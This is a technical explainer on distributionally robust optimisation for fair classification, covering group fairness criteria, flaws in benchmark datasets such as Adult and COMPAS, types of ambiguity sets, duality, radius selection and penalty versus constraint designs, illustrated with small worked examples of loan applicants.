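# Distributionally robust optimisation for fair classifiers: ambiguity sets and fairness constraints

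## Fair classification and the limits of one training sample

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a statistical model to perform well under every probability distribution in a chosen set, not only the distribution of its training data. Researchers in algorithmic fairness adopted it because a classifier can treat two groups alike in its training data and then treat them quite differently when a bank, an employer or a court applies it to other people.

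A binary classifier takes a list of facts about a person, the features X, and returns one of two predictions. Here Ŷ = 1 is the favourable prediction, such as granting a loan, and Ŷ = 0 is refusal. The label Y is the correct answer, which for a loan is whether the applicant would repay. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and predicts 1 when the sum reaches a threshold. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts from logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

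Training means choosing the weights, written θ. The usual method takes N past cases and a loss function ℓ, which is large when the prediction is bad, and looks for the weights with the smallest average loss:

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The standard loss for logistic regression is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. A probability of 0.9 on the true label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The average loss over the N cases is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which gives each training sample weight 1/N, and robust training changes this distribution.

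An average gives little weight to small groups. If a minority makes up 5% of the sample, doubling its error rate from 10% to 20% raises the overall error rate by only half a percentage point. A training procedure that minimises average error will therefore allow this if it reduces errors elsewhere by slightly more. Detecting the problem requires recording a sensitive attribute A, the feature (such as sex or ethnicity) that defines the groups, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. Deleting A from the features does not make a classifier fair, since other features carry much of the same information. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, list occupation and working hours as stand-ins for gender, and postcode as a stand-in for race. Taskesen and colleagues therefore use A during training to measure and limit unfairness, but their classifiers do not need it to make decisions.

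### Three group criteria

The meaning of "treating groups alike" is open to dispute. Three definitions cover most of the work on robust classifiers, and Caton and Haas give all three as equations between conditional probabilities.

- Demographic parity asks for equal rates of positive decisions: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0).
- Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates, so it looks only at people whose label is positive: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1).
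- Equalized odds asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Demographic parity can conflict with equal opportunity and equalized odds. Suppose that 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 would repay a loan. A classifier that makes no mistakes accepts 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Equal opportunity places no limit on decisions about people who would not repay. A lender could accept half of them in group 1 and none in group 0 and still satisfy it. Equalized odds rules this out by also requiring equal acceptance rates among people who would not repay.

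In practice nobody gets exact equality, so one measures an unfairness gap, the absolute difference between the two groups in the relevant rate. For equal opportunity it is

U = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) |

and equalized odds has two such gaps. A small gap is not worth much by itself. As Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, note, a classifier that accepts everybody has a gap of zero under any distribution whatever. The aim has to be a small gap together with a small loss.

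### Ten applicants

Suppose a lender's data contain ten qualified applicants (people who would repay), six in group 1 and four in group 0. The classifier accepts five of the six and three of the four. The true positive rates are 5/6 ≈ 0.833 and 3/4 = 0.75, so the equal opportunity gap is 0.083, which most people would call close to fair.

Changing a single decision can quadruple the measured unfairness or reverse its direction. If the classifier rejects one more applicant from group 0, that group's rate drops to 2/4 and the gap rises from 0.083 to 0.333. If it instead rejects one more applicant from group 1, the gap is still 0.083, but group 0 is now favoured, with a rate of 0.75 compared with 0.667 for group 1.

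Group 0's rate is computed from only four people, so changing the decision for one of them changes the rate by 0.25. Suppose the classifier is perfectly fair and accepts qualified people from either group with probability 0.8. With samples of six and four, the difference between the two observed rates still has a standard deviation of √(0.16/6 + 0.16/4) ≈ 0.26, so gaps of 0.25 will often arise by chance. With 600 and 400 people, the standard deviation is 0.026. Enlarging only the bigger group barely helps, since with 6,000 people in group 1 and four in group 0 the standard deviation is still 0.20. Equal opportunity counts only people with a positive label, so the relevant sample is smaller than the whole group.

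### The benchmark datasets

Published experiments run into the same arithmetic, because several of the standard datasets are small. Four of them recur in the work on robust fair classifiers, with the sensitive attributes that Wang and colleagues use:

- Adult has 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is gender.
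- COMPAS has 6,172 criminal defendants in the version that Wang and colleagues use. The task is to predict whether a defendant reoffends within two years, and the sensitive attribute is ethnicity.
- Drug, which is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Drug Consumption (Quantified)* (2016), has 1,885 survey respondents with personality scores. The task is to predict drug use, and the sensitive attribute is ethnicity.
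- Arrhythmia, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Arrhythmia* (1997), has 452 patients and 279 attributes. The task is to tell a normal heart rhythm from an abnormal one, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

Adult and COMPAS also dominate the wider field, although neither dataset deserves quite so much trust. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used Adult and 30 that used COMPAS, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses both in its main experiments.

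The main problem with Adult is its income threshold. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker, who donated the dataset in 1996, meant it for comparing learning algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to their source and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but the 89th percentile among women. So only about one woman in nine has a positive label. A plain logistic regression reaches 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women, because "below the threshold" is nearly always right for them. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold, the size of the fairness violations changed, as did the amount of accuracy lost by using a fairness method. At high thresholds there were so few positive labels that they could hardly compare methods on equal opportunity.

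COMPAS is a commercial risk score, and the dataset comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which matched the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica made a mistake in building its two-year file by dropping people it had observed for less than two years unless they had already reoffended. The file of 7,214 people therefore has 998 too many recidivists and a two-year recidivism rate of 45.1% instead of the correct 36.2%. The mistake barely changes the COMPAS score's false positive and false negative rates, so it affects comparisons of those rates less than it affects anything that depends on how common reoffending is.

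A more recent criticism is that fairness research relies on too few datasets. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) faults three popular ones, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, for contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and severe coding mistakes. The study ran seven established fairness methods and a baseline on 44 datasets with various choices of sensitive attribute, training 5,440 models. The ranking of the methods shifted considerably from case to case, and no method was consistently best. Often a method changed the scores by no more than 0.01. I would read a win on two or three of the four benchmarks above as a sign that a method can work, but as weak evidence that it would beat its rivals on another dataset.

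### Why fairness on the sample may not carry over

Three different things can go wrong between the training data and later use, and they call for different remedies.

One problem is sampling error, where the training data come from the right population but there are too few of them. In the Drug data, 1,720 of the 1,885 respondents are white and only 165 are not. Wang and colleagues train on random draws of 300 people, which for the Drug data include about 26 non-white respondents on average, and even fewer with a positive label. Training makes the problem worse than the example of the ten applicants suggests, because a procedure that searches for a classifier with a small gap will tend to find one whose gap is small partly by luck on this sample.

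In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on COMPAS, both in the ordinary way and with three fairness methods, using gender as the sensitive attribute. In every case, unfairness was higher on held-out data than on the training data, most clearly when the training set was small. Some of the fairness methods reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it. Laakom and colleagues also prove that replacing one person in the sample changes a slightly smoothed version of the demographic parity gap by at most 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. This bound is about 0.019 for groups of 50 and 5,000, and about 0.0008 if the same 5,050 people are split evenly.

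More data from the same population reduces a classifier's sampling error, but it doesn't help when the people it is later used to classify differ systematically from those in the training data. Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on census data from one US state, tested them on another, and found that accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen.

Records can be wrong even when the sample comes from the right population, and collecting more records with the same fault makes an estimate more precise without correcting it. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that COMPAS has this problem with both Y and A. The label is meant to capture reoffending but records re-arrest, which depends on where and how the police work, so the errors are correlated with race. Race often comes from an officer's report, and one study cited in the paper found such reports inconsistent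 for everyone except people recorded as Black. Among the ten applicants, suppose that one of the three accepted members of group 0 really belongs to group 1. The true rates are then 2/3 for group 0 and 6/7 for group 1, and the gap is 0.19 instead of 0.083.

### Training against the worst distribution

Robust training replaces the single empirical distribution with an ambiguity set 𝓑, a set of distributions that the trainer regards as plausible given the data. In general form the problem is

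min over θ of max over Q in 𝓑 of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; X, Y) ]

where E_Q is the expected value under the distribution Q. For each candidate classifier, find the distribution in the set under which its expected loss is highest. Then choose the classifier for which this highest loss is lowest. Fairness can enter in the same worst-case manner, as a penalty on the gap or as a constraint. Wang and colleagues, for instance, require U to stay below a tolerance η under every distribution in the set.

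The idea is older than machine learning. In Abraham Wald's maximin model, from mid-twentieth-century decision theory, the preferred decision is the one whose worst outcome is best. Robust optimisation became a separate discipline in the 1970s and applied this rule to engineering and planning problems with uncertain parameters. In distributionally robust optimisation, the uncertain object is a whole probability distribution.

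If the ambiguity set 𝓑 contains only the empirical distribution, the problem is ordinary training. If it contains every distribution, the worst case is so bad that the solution is useless. Between these extremes, the set may contain distributions close to the data, distributions that share certain averages with it, or reweightings of the training points. The guarantee covers only the distributions in the set. A set large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability protects against sampling error. It protects against a change in the population only if it also contains the new population's distribution, and against wrong records only if it includes distributions in which some labels or group memberships differ from the recorded ones.

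The worst-case gap, the maximum over the ambiguity set, can differ between classifiers that are equally fair on the training data. Suppose two classifiers make identical decisions about all ten applicants, so both have a gap of 0.083. Under the first, an accepted applicant from group 0 is just above the acceptance threshold, while everyone else is far from it. Under the second, nobody is near the threshold. If the ambiguity set allows small shifts in each applicant's features, the worst-case gap is 0.333 for the first classifier and still 0.083 for the second.

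## What an ambiguity set contains

The two classifiers at the end of the last section had different worst-case gaps only because the ambiguity set allowed small shifts in the applicants' features. If it had allowed only changes to the applicants' weights, the gaps would have been the same, because both classifiers accept and reject the same people. The choice of ambiguity set therefore determines which of a classifier's weaknesses robust training can detect.

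The inner maximisation acts like an adversary, an imaginary opponent who sees the classifier and then picks the distribution in the set on which it performs worst. With weighted perturbations, the adversary can change the weights of the observed people but not their features. In a Wasserstein ball, it can move people to new feature values, with a limit on how far it can move them overall. In a moment-based set, it can give people any feature values, provided that certain averages stay the same.

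### Reweighting the sample

A weighted perturbation replaces the equal weights 1/N with other weights q₁, …, q_N, which cannot be negative and must sum to 1. To keep the new weights near the old ones, one usually limits an f-divergence:

D(q) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(N qᵢ)

Here N qᵢ is the factor by which the weight of sample i has changed, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so equal weights give a divergence of zero. The f-divergence ball of radius ρ contains every weighting with D(q) ≤ ρ. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the two most common choices, f(t) = t log t for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and f(t) = (t − 1)² for the χ² divergence. If four people receive weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25, the factors are 1.6, 0.4, 1 and 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.096 and the χ² divergence is 0.18. Each divergence is largest when one person has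 all the weight, reaching log N for Kullback-Leibler and N − 1 for χ², and a ball with that radius contains every weighting of the sample.

These balls contain no distribution with mass on an unobserved point. Such a point starts with weight zero, so giving it any positive weight is an infinite relative increase, which makes the divergence infinite for both functions f. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) counts this among the shortcomings of f-divergences and uses it to motivate Wasserstein balls. One exception is the total variation distance, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which stays finite when new points gain mass. Its full ball of radius ρ therefore lets the adversary move a fraction ρ of the mass anywhere. Most of the literature nevertheless uses a restricted version that stays on the observed points, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust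 Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024).

How much can reweighting change an average? For the χ² divergence, a formula in the survey implies that for any bounded quantity g and any Q in the ball,

E_Q[g] ≤ average of g in the data + √(ρ × variance of g in the data)

If g is the same for everybody in the sample, its variance is zero and reweighting cannot change its average at all.

### Moving the sample

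A Wasserstein ball requires a ground cost c(z, z′), which is the cost of moving one unit of probability mass from data point z′ to data point z. Each data point consists of features, a sensitive attribute and a label. A transport plan specifies how much mass moves from each training sample to each destination. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution and another distribution Q is the lowest total cost of any plan that turns one into the other. Since the total mass is 1, this is also the average cost per unit of mass. The type-1 ball of radius ρ contains all distributions within distance ρ of the empirical distribution.

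The type-p distance is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the cost, so a higher p gives long moves more weight. In the limit, type ∞, only the longest move counts, so the type-∞ ball lets each person move by at most ρ. The type-1 ball limits only the average move, so the adversary can leave most people in place and move a few of them a long way. Chu (2026) states in *Concave Certificates* that, at the same radius, a higher type never gives a larger worst-case loss.

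With a radius of zero, the ball contains only the empirical distribution. Once the radius reaches the largest distance between any two possible data points, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst point. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes, this recovers classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities.

For fair classification, Taskesen and colleagues use the ground cost

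c = ‖x − x′‖ + κ_A |a − a′| + κ_Y |y − y′|

The first term is the distance between the features, so the result depends on their units, and analysts normally rescale the features first. κ_A and κ_Y are the amounts added to the ground cost for changing a person's recorded group and label, respectively. Taskesen and colleagues interpret them as the analyst's trust in those records, with an infinite value meaning complete trust. A different ground cost can express which people count as similar, and work on individual fairness builds on this idea.

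Taskesen and colleagues also require every distribution in the set to keep the observed share of each combination of group and label. If both prices are infinite, this follows automatically, and Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, show what the ball then looks like. Write p(a, y) for the share of people with A = a and Y = y, and W(a, y) for the distance that the adversary moves the feature distribution of those people. For type 1 the ball contains exactly the distributions that keep the shares and satisfy

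Σ p(a, y) W(a, y) ≤ ρ

The adversary can move a small group further than a large one, because a type-1 ball limits the average movement over the whole sample. With a radius of 0.125, an adversary that moves only one group can shift its members by 0.25 on average if the group makes up half the sample, and by 2.5 if it makes up 5%. A type-∞ ball limits how far each person can move, so the limit is the same whatever the size of the group.

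### Fixing only averages

A moment-based set, the oldest kind, contains all distributions under which chosen quantities have specified averages. Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimisation to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

The simplest version fixes the mean of every feature, and a stricter one also fixes the covariance matrix, which records the variances of the features and how they vary together. Estimates from a sample are never exact, so Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed a set with some slack in 2010. With an estimated mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, it contains every distribution that satisfies two conditions:

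(E_Q[X] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E_Q[X] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁

E_Q[(X − μ̂)(X − μ̂)ᵀ] ⪯ γ₂ Σ̂

For a single feature, the mean can be at most √γ₁ standard deviations from its estimate, and the average squared distance from the estimated mean can be at most γ₂ times the estimated variance. The symbol ⪯ means that this second limit also holds for every weighted sum of features. With γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1, the mean is fixed and the variance can be no larger than in the data. Kuhn and colleagues report that γ₁ and γ₂ can be chosen so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence.

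Very different distributions can have the same mean and covariance, and the worst of them often puts all its mass on a few points, which is implausible for incomes or exam scores. Fixing third and fourth moments would exclude some of these distributions, but the resulting optimisation problems are NP-hard in general, so no known efficient algorithm solves all of them. Statistics matching, the most common moment-based approach in fair classification, partly avoids implausible distributions by keeping the observed features and letting the adversary choose only label probabilities.

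### Four applicants under each set

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature x and accepts an applicant if x is at least 0. The data contain four qualified applicants. The two in group 1 have x = 1 and x = 2, and the two in group 0 have x = 0.5 and x = 3. The classifier accepts all four, so both true positive rates are 1 and the equal opportunity gap is 0. For every set in the table below, each applicant's group and label are fixed, but a reweighting may change the sizes of the groups as long as neither disappears.

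| Ambiguity set | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| All reweightings | 0 |
| Type-∞ Wasserstein ball, radius 0.125 | 0 |
| Type-2 Wasserstein ball, radius 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Type-1 Wasserstein ball, radius 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Group means and variances fixed | 0.338 |
| Group means fixed | 1 |

The classifier accepts an applicant at exactly 0, so the adversary has to move people slightly below 0 to get them rejected. The adversary can therefore approach the positive values in the table but not reach them.

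Reweighting leaves the gap at 0 here, however large the radius is. The true positive rate in group 0 is the weight of its accepted members divided by the weight of all its members. Both members are accepted, so the rate is 1 whatever the weights are, and the same holds for group 1. Reweighting can widen the gap when a group has a rejected member. Among the ten applicants of the last section, group 0 had one rejected member, and doubling that person's weight lowers the group's rate from 3/4 to 3/5 and raises the gap from 0.083 to 0.233.

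*Wasserstein balls.* Each applicant has a mass of 0.25. The smallest shift that gets an applicant rejected moves the one at 0.5 to just below 0. Its type-1 distance is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is the full radius of the ball. Half of group 0 is now rejected, while group 1 still has an acceptance rate of 1, so the gap is 0.5. With the same radius, only half the mass of the group 1 applicant at x = 1 could be moved across the threshold, for a gap of 0.25.

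Under type 2, the squared budget is 0.125² = 0.015625, and moving a mass m by 0.5 uses m × 0.5² of it. So m is at most 0.0625, a quarter of the applicant's mass, and the gap is 0.0625/0.5 = 0.125. Under type ∞, nobody can reach the threshold, because the nearest applicant is 0.5 away and nobody can move further than 0.125.

Suppose the ambiguity set fixes the mean of x at 1.5 in group 1 and 1.75 in group 0. The adversary can then put 99% of group 0 at −0.01 and the remaining 1% at 175.99. The mean is still −0.0099 + 1.7599 = 1.75, but the classifier accepts only 1% of the group. With group 1 unchanged, the gap is 0.99. Shrinking the 1% towards zero while keeping the mean fixed brings the gap arbitrarily close to 1.

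Such extreme values may be impossible, and a moment-based set can exclude them by limiting the range of x. If x is at most 10, a mean of 1.5 requires at least 15% of group 1 to have x ≥ 0, because each of those people adds at most 10 to the group's total and everyone else has a negative x. The largest gap is then 0.85, with group 1 as the disadvantaged group.

*Fixed means and variances.* Cantelli's inequality limits how much of a distribution can be far below its mean. For a mean μ > 0 and a variance σ²,

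P(X ≤ 0) ≤ σ² / (σ² + μ²)

In group 0 both values are 1.25 from the mean, so the variance is 1.5625 and the bound is 1.5625/(1.5625 + 3.0625) = 0.338. In group 1 the variance is 0.25 and the bound is 0.25/(0.25 + 2.25) = 0.1. The gap is largest, at 0.338, when the adversary changes only group 0. The worst distribution puts about 34% of group 0 just below 0 and the rest near 2.64. Delage and Ye's ambiguity set with γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 2 allows a variance of up to 3.125 in group 0, which raises the largest gap to 0.505.

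These numbers can't be used to rank the sets by strength, because each radius was chosen arbitrarily. At a type-1 radius of 0.05, for instance, the gap is at most 0.2, less than with fixed means and variances. Under reweighting, however, the gap is zero at every radius, so a check that only reweights the data can never show that one qualified applicant in group 0 is much closer to rejection than anybody in group 1.

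### Duality and the price of movement

In the example one could find the worst distribution by inspection. With many features and thousands of samples, the adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from, and practical methods rely on a theorem that reduces the search to one extra number. Let ψ be any function of a data point, such as the loss. For the type-1 ball of radius ρ,

max over Q of E_Q[ψ(Z)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + (1/N) Σᵢ max over z of [ψ(z) − λ c(z, zᵢ)] }

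Here "max" includes limits that no single distribution or point reaches. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for any ρ > 0 if ψ has a finite average on the data and is upper semicontinuous (roughly, it takes the higher value wherever it jumps). The theorem also covers ground costs that are not distances. For type p, one replaces ρ and c with their p-th powers.

The dual variable λ is a penalty per unit of transport cost. Suppose that we replace the adversary's fixed budget ρ with this penalty and add λρ to the objective. Any distribution within the original budget incurs a penalty of at most λρ, so the change does not lower its objective value. The right-hand side is therefore at least as large as the left for every λ ≥ 0. The theorem adds that the two sides are equal at the minimising λ. Without a shared budget, each sample can be treated separately, by finding the destination z that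 maximises ψ minus the penalty for moving there.

The four applicants show how this works. Because the shares are fixed and group 0 is half the sample, its rejection rate is the expected value of a function ψ that equals 2 for a rejected member of group 0 and 0 for everybody else. Count x = 0 as a rejection, to satisfy the condition on jumps. Moving the applicant at 0.5 gains 2 and costs 0.5λ, moving the applicant at 3 gains 2 and costs 3λ, and moving anybody in group 1 gains nothing. With a radius of 0.1, the quantity to minimise is

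0.1λ + ¼ max(0, 2 − 0.5λ) + ¼ max(0, 2 − 3λ)

It equals 0.425 at λ = 3 and 0.5 at λ = 5, and reaches its minimum of 0.4 at λ = 4. A direct calculation gives the same value, because a radius of 0.1 allows a mass of 0.2, which is 40% of group 0, to move a distance of 0.5. At λ = 4, the penalty for moving the nearer applicant equals the resulting increase in the gap. This λ is also the rate at which the worst-case gap grows with the radius, so raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.125 raises the gap by 4 × 0.025 = 0.1, to the 0.5 in the table.

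The worst case over a type-∞ ball can be written without a dual multiplier, because each sample can move up to distance ρ regardless of how far the others move. It is the average, over the samples, of the largest value of ψ within distance ρ of each one. Ehyaei and colleagues state this result alongside the formula for finite types.

Duality also connects robust training with the penalty on large weights that statisticians have long used to prevent overfitting. Suppose the loss never rises by more than L per unit of movement. With the multiplier set to λ = L, no move raises the loss by more than λ times the distance moved, so the worst-case loss in the type-1 ball is at most the average training loss plus Lρ. For logistic regression with trusted labels, this bound is exact and L measures the size of the weights, so the robust problem amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.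 Chu points out that such bounds are often too pessimistic for more complicated models.

The shortcut fails for the unfairness gap because an acceptance decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so there is no finite L. Ehyaei and colleagues give this as a reason why standard bounds do not cover common fairness measures. One can instead replace the decision with a smoother surrogate or, as with the four applicants, calculate how far applicants must move to cross the threshold.

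### Choosing the radius

The textbook approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the true loss with the same probability, for every classifier at once. Such radii come from concentration bounds, which limit how far an empirical distribution is likely to be from the distribution that generated it.

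For Wasserstein balls, these radii shrink very slowly as the sample size N grows. Chu notes that the required radius in n dimensions is of the order N^(−1/n), whereas the error of an ordinary average is of the order N^(−1/2). With ten features, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times as much for the error of an average. For 300 people and ten features, ignoring constants, N^(−1/n) is 0.57 and N^(−1/2) is 0.058. The constants add to the problem because they depend on how often the unknown distribution produces extreme values, so analysts have to replace them with cautious guesses.

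A radius that is too large makes the result useless. In the four-applicant example, a type-1 radius of 0.75 is enough to move both members of group 1 below the threshold, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75, and the worst-case gap is then 1. Training against such a ball favours classifiers that hardly respond to the features. A strict fairness constraint over a very large ball leads towards the trivial classifier that accepts everybody.

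The theoretical radii are so large because they guarantee more than a lender needs. If the true distribution is in the ball, the bound holds for every function of the data, including highly irregular ones, but a lender needs it only for the losses and acceptance rates of the classifiers under consideration. A ball can provide this narrower guarantee without containing the true distribution. For example, a χ² ball around the sample only reweights the N observed points, so it can never contain a continuous true distribution. But if its radius is 3.84/N, the bound given earlier adds at most √(3.84 × variance/N), or 1.96 standard errors, to an average, which is the usual 95% margin of error. Kuhn and colleagues describe general results of this kind for the optimal value of a decision problem, with f-divergence radii that shrink like 1/N.

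Wasserstein balls can be much smaller than the textbook approach suggests. Kuhn and colleagues summarise work by Jose Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro on how the effect of robustness depends on the rate at which the radius shrinks. If the radius shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), robustness has a negligible effect compared with sampling error. At exactly this rate, it acts as a regulariser of about the same size as the sampling error. If the radius shrinks more slowly, as N^(−1/n) does when n is greater than 2, robustness dominates. So N^(−1/2) seems the right order of magnitude if sampling error is the only concern, but the constant in front must still be chosen.

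More data never removes the conservatism of a moment-based set because, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, even knowing the low-order moments exactly does not identify the distribution. If the lender confirmed from a million applicants that group 0 has mean 1.75 and variance 1.5625, Cantelli's bound would still be 0.338.

In practice, an analyst can choose the radius by cross-validation. This involves splitting the training data into, for example, five parts, training on four with each candidate radius, and measuring performance on the fifth. The analyst repeats this with each part held out in turn and picks the radius with the best average result. For fair classification, "best" must account for both loss and unfairness, for example by taking the smallest loss among the radii whose held-out fairness gap is below a limit. Cross-validation adapts to the data and usually avoids the overly large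 radii that theory gives, but it loses their guarantee. It is also least reliable for small groups, where fairness matters most. If a held-out part contains only a handful of qualified members of the smaller group, the chosen radius may depend more on chance than on the classifier.

Held-out data come from the same population as the training data, so cross-validation gives little information about the radius needed for a different population. Choosing that radius requires data from elsewhere, or a judgement about how far people's features could plausibly shift. Such a judgement is easiest to express with a type-∞ ball. For example, suppose recorded incomes might be wrong by up to $1,000 and other features are exact. If the ground cost equals the size of the change in income and is infinite for any other change, the radius is $1,000.

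## Adding fairness as a penalty or a constraint

The ambiguity set determines which distributions the training procedure considers, but not how the procedure should treat the unfairness gap U under them. With a single known distribution, there are two usual approaches. A fairness penalty adds αU to the loss that training minimises, where α ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. A fairness constraint sets a tolerance η, and training minimises the loss among classifiers with U ≤ η.

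A penalty sets how much the loss must fall to justify a larger fairness gap. With a penalty weight of α = 0.2, widening the gap by 0.1 improves the training objective if it lowers the loss by more than 0.02. The analyst learns the final gap only after training. A constraint instead sets the largest acceptable gap, and the analyst sees after training how much accuracy was lost. For a single distribution, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience, because an analyst can usually raise α until the gap is small enough. It matters more in robust training, because the distribution with the highest loss may not be the one with the largest gap.

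### Four robust designs

Taskesen and colleagues use a single adversary, who maximises the loss and the penalty together:

min over θ of max over Q in 𝓑 of { E_Q[ℓ] + α U(θ, Q) }

If the optimal value is v, the loss plus α times the gap is at most v under every distribution in the set. This bound on the sum can leave the gap only weakly bounded. Suppose the set contains only two distributions, Q₁ and Q₂, and a classifier has a loss of 0.6 and a gap of 0.1 under Q₁, and a loss of 0.4 and a gap of 0.5 under Q₂. With α = 0.2 the totals are 0.62 and 0.50, so the adversary picks Q₁. Even if the gap under Q₂ were 1, the total there would be 0.60 and the objective would still be 0.62. A large enough α would make the adversary switch to Q₂, but training would also give up more accuracy for fairness.

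Wang and colleagues give the loss and the gap separate worst cases:

min over θ of max over Q in 𝓑 of E_Q[ℓ], subject to max over Q in 𝓑 of U(θ, Q) ≤ η

The gap is now at most η under every distribution in the set, regardless of the loss. With η = 0.1, the classifier in the example would violate the constraint because its gap under Q₂ is too large. This design is cautious because the worst loss and the worst gap may occur under different distributions.

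The same design can handle several criteria at once. In the general form that Ehyaei and colleagues use, equalized odds requires the true positive gap and the false positive gap each to stay within the tolerance under its own worst distribution. Each gap must be checked in both directions. Suppose the true positive rate in the data is 0.05 higher in group 1, and the distributions in the set can raise this difference by up to 0.10 or lower it by up to 0.25. The gap can then reach 0.15 in favour of group 1 or 0.20 in favour of group 0, so the worst-case gap is 0.20.

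Small groups make such a constraint much harder to satisfy. For a type-∞ Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, Ehyaei and colleagues show that the following condition is sufficient:

(share of people within ρ of the decision boundary) / (share of the smaller group) + gap in the data ≤ η

For equal opportunity, "group" here means the group's qualified members. If 1% of all people are that close to the boundary, the first term is 0.025 when the smaller group makes up 40% of the population and 0.2 when it makes up 5%. The condition is deliberately pessimistic because it allows for the case where all the borderline people are in the smaller group.

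Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, require the gap to stay within the tolerance for every reweighting of the training points in the ambiguity set. The constraint has the same form as with separate worst cases. If the set includes all reweightings, as in their general formulation, the requirement is extremely strict. Among the ten applicants of the first section, the adversary can put half the weight on an accepted member of group 1 and half on the rejected member of group 0, which makes the rates 1 and 0 and the gap 1.

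This works whenever one group has an accepted member and the other has a rejected one, so for demographic parity, any tolerance below 1 rules out every deterministic classifier except those that accept or reject everybody in the training data. Equalized odds would also allow a classifier that makes no mistakes on the training data. Mandal and colleagues let the method choose at random among several classifiers, but the acceptance probabilities of any two people from different groups still cannot differ by more than the tolerance. Allowing useful classifiers requires restricting the weights, for instance to an f-divergence ball.

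Another approach constrains the weights on the training examples. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) trains on weights that give the qualified members of both groups nearly equal total weight. It calls this a "reweighting surrogate" because the condition places no limit on the classifier's predictions. For the ten applicants, weights of 1/12 for each member of group 1 and 1/8 for each member of group 0 satisfy the condition exactly. The classifier's gap is still 0.083, and a classifier that accepted all of group 1 and none of group 0 would also satisfy the condition.

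The remaining design checks fairness on the training sample only. Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification*, choose among predictors that are fair on the training data, while the adversary picks label probabilities that maximise the log-loss:

min over p fair on the sample, of max over Q in 𝓑 of E_Q[ −log p(Y) ]

Here p(Y) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the label. The design limits the worst-case log-loss, so accuracy is robust in that sense, but it does not guarantee that fairness is robust. Suppose each group has two people with a positive label and the classifier accepts one of the two in each group, so the equal opportunity gap is 0. If the rejected one in group 0 is in fact unqualified, the true positive rates are 1 in group 0 and 1/2 in group 1. The adversary may choose such labels, but the training problem counts only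 their effect on the loss.

Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, and this adversary does not change features or groups. The demographic parity gap is therefore the same under all the adversary's distributions as in the sample, so guarding against this adversary gives no protection when applicants have different features or a different mix of them. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, a standard method reduced the gap to 0.02 or less on the COMPAS training data. When the same data were reweighted so that the distribution of each feature looked almost unchanged, the gap was at least 0.2.

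### Group rates and fixed shares

The duality theorem of the last section finds the worst expected value of a fixed function. The expected loss has this form, but a true positive rate is a ratio:

Q(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = Q(Ŷ = 1, A = a, Y = 1) / Q(A = a, Y = 1)

The adversary can change both the numerator and the denominator of the rate, so the rate is not linear in Q. Suppose qualified members of group 0 make up 10% of one population, where the classifier accepts all of them, and 40% of another, where it accepts half. The rates are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. In an equal mixture of the two populations, qualified members of group 0 make up 25% of the total and those the classifier accepts make up 15%, so the rate is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

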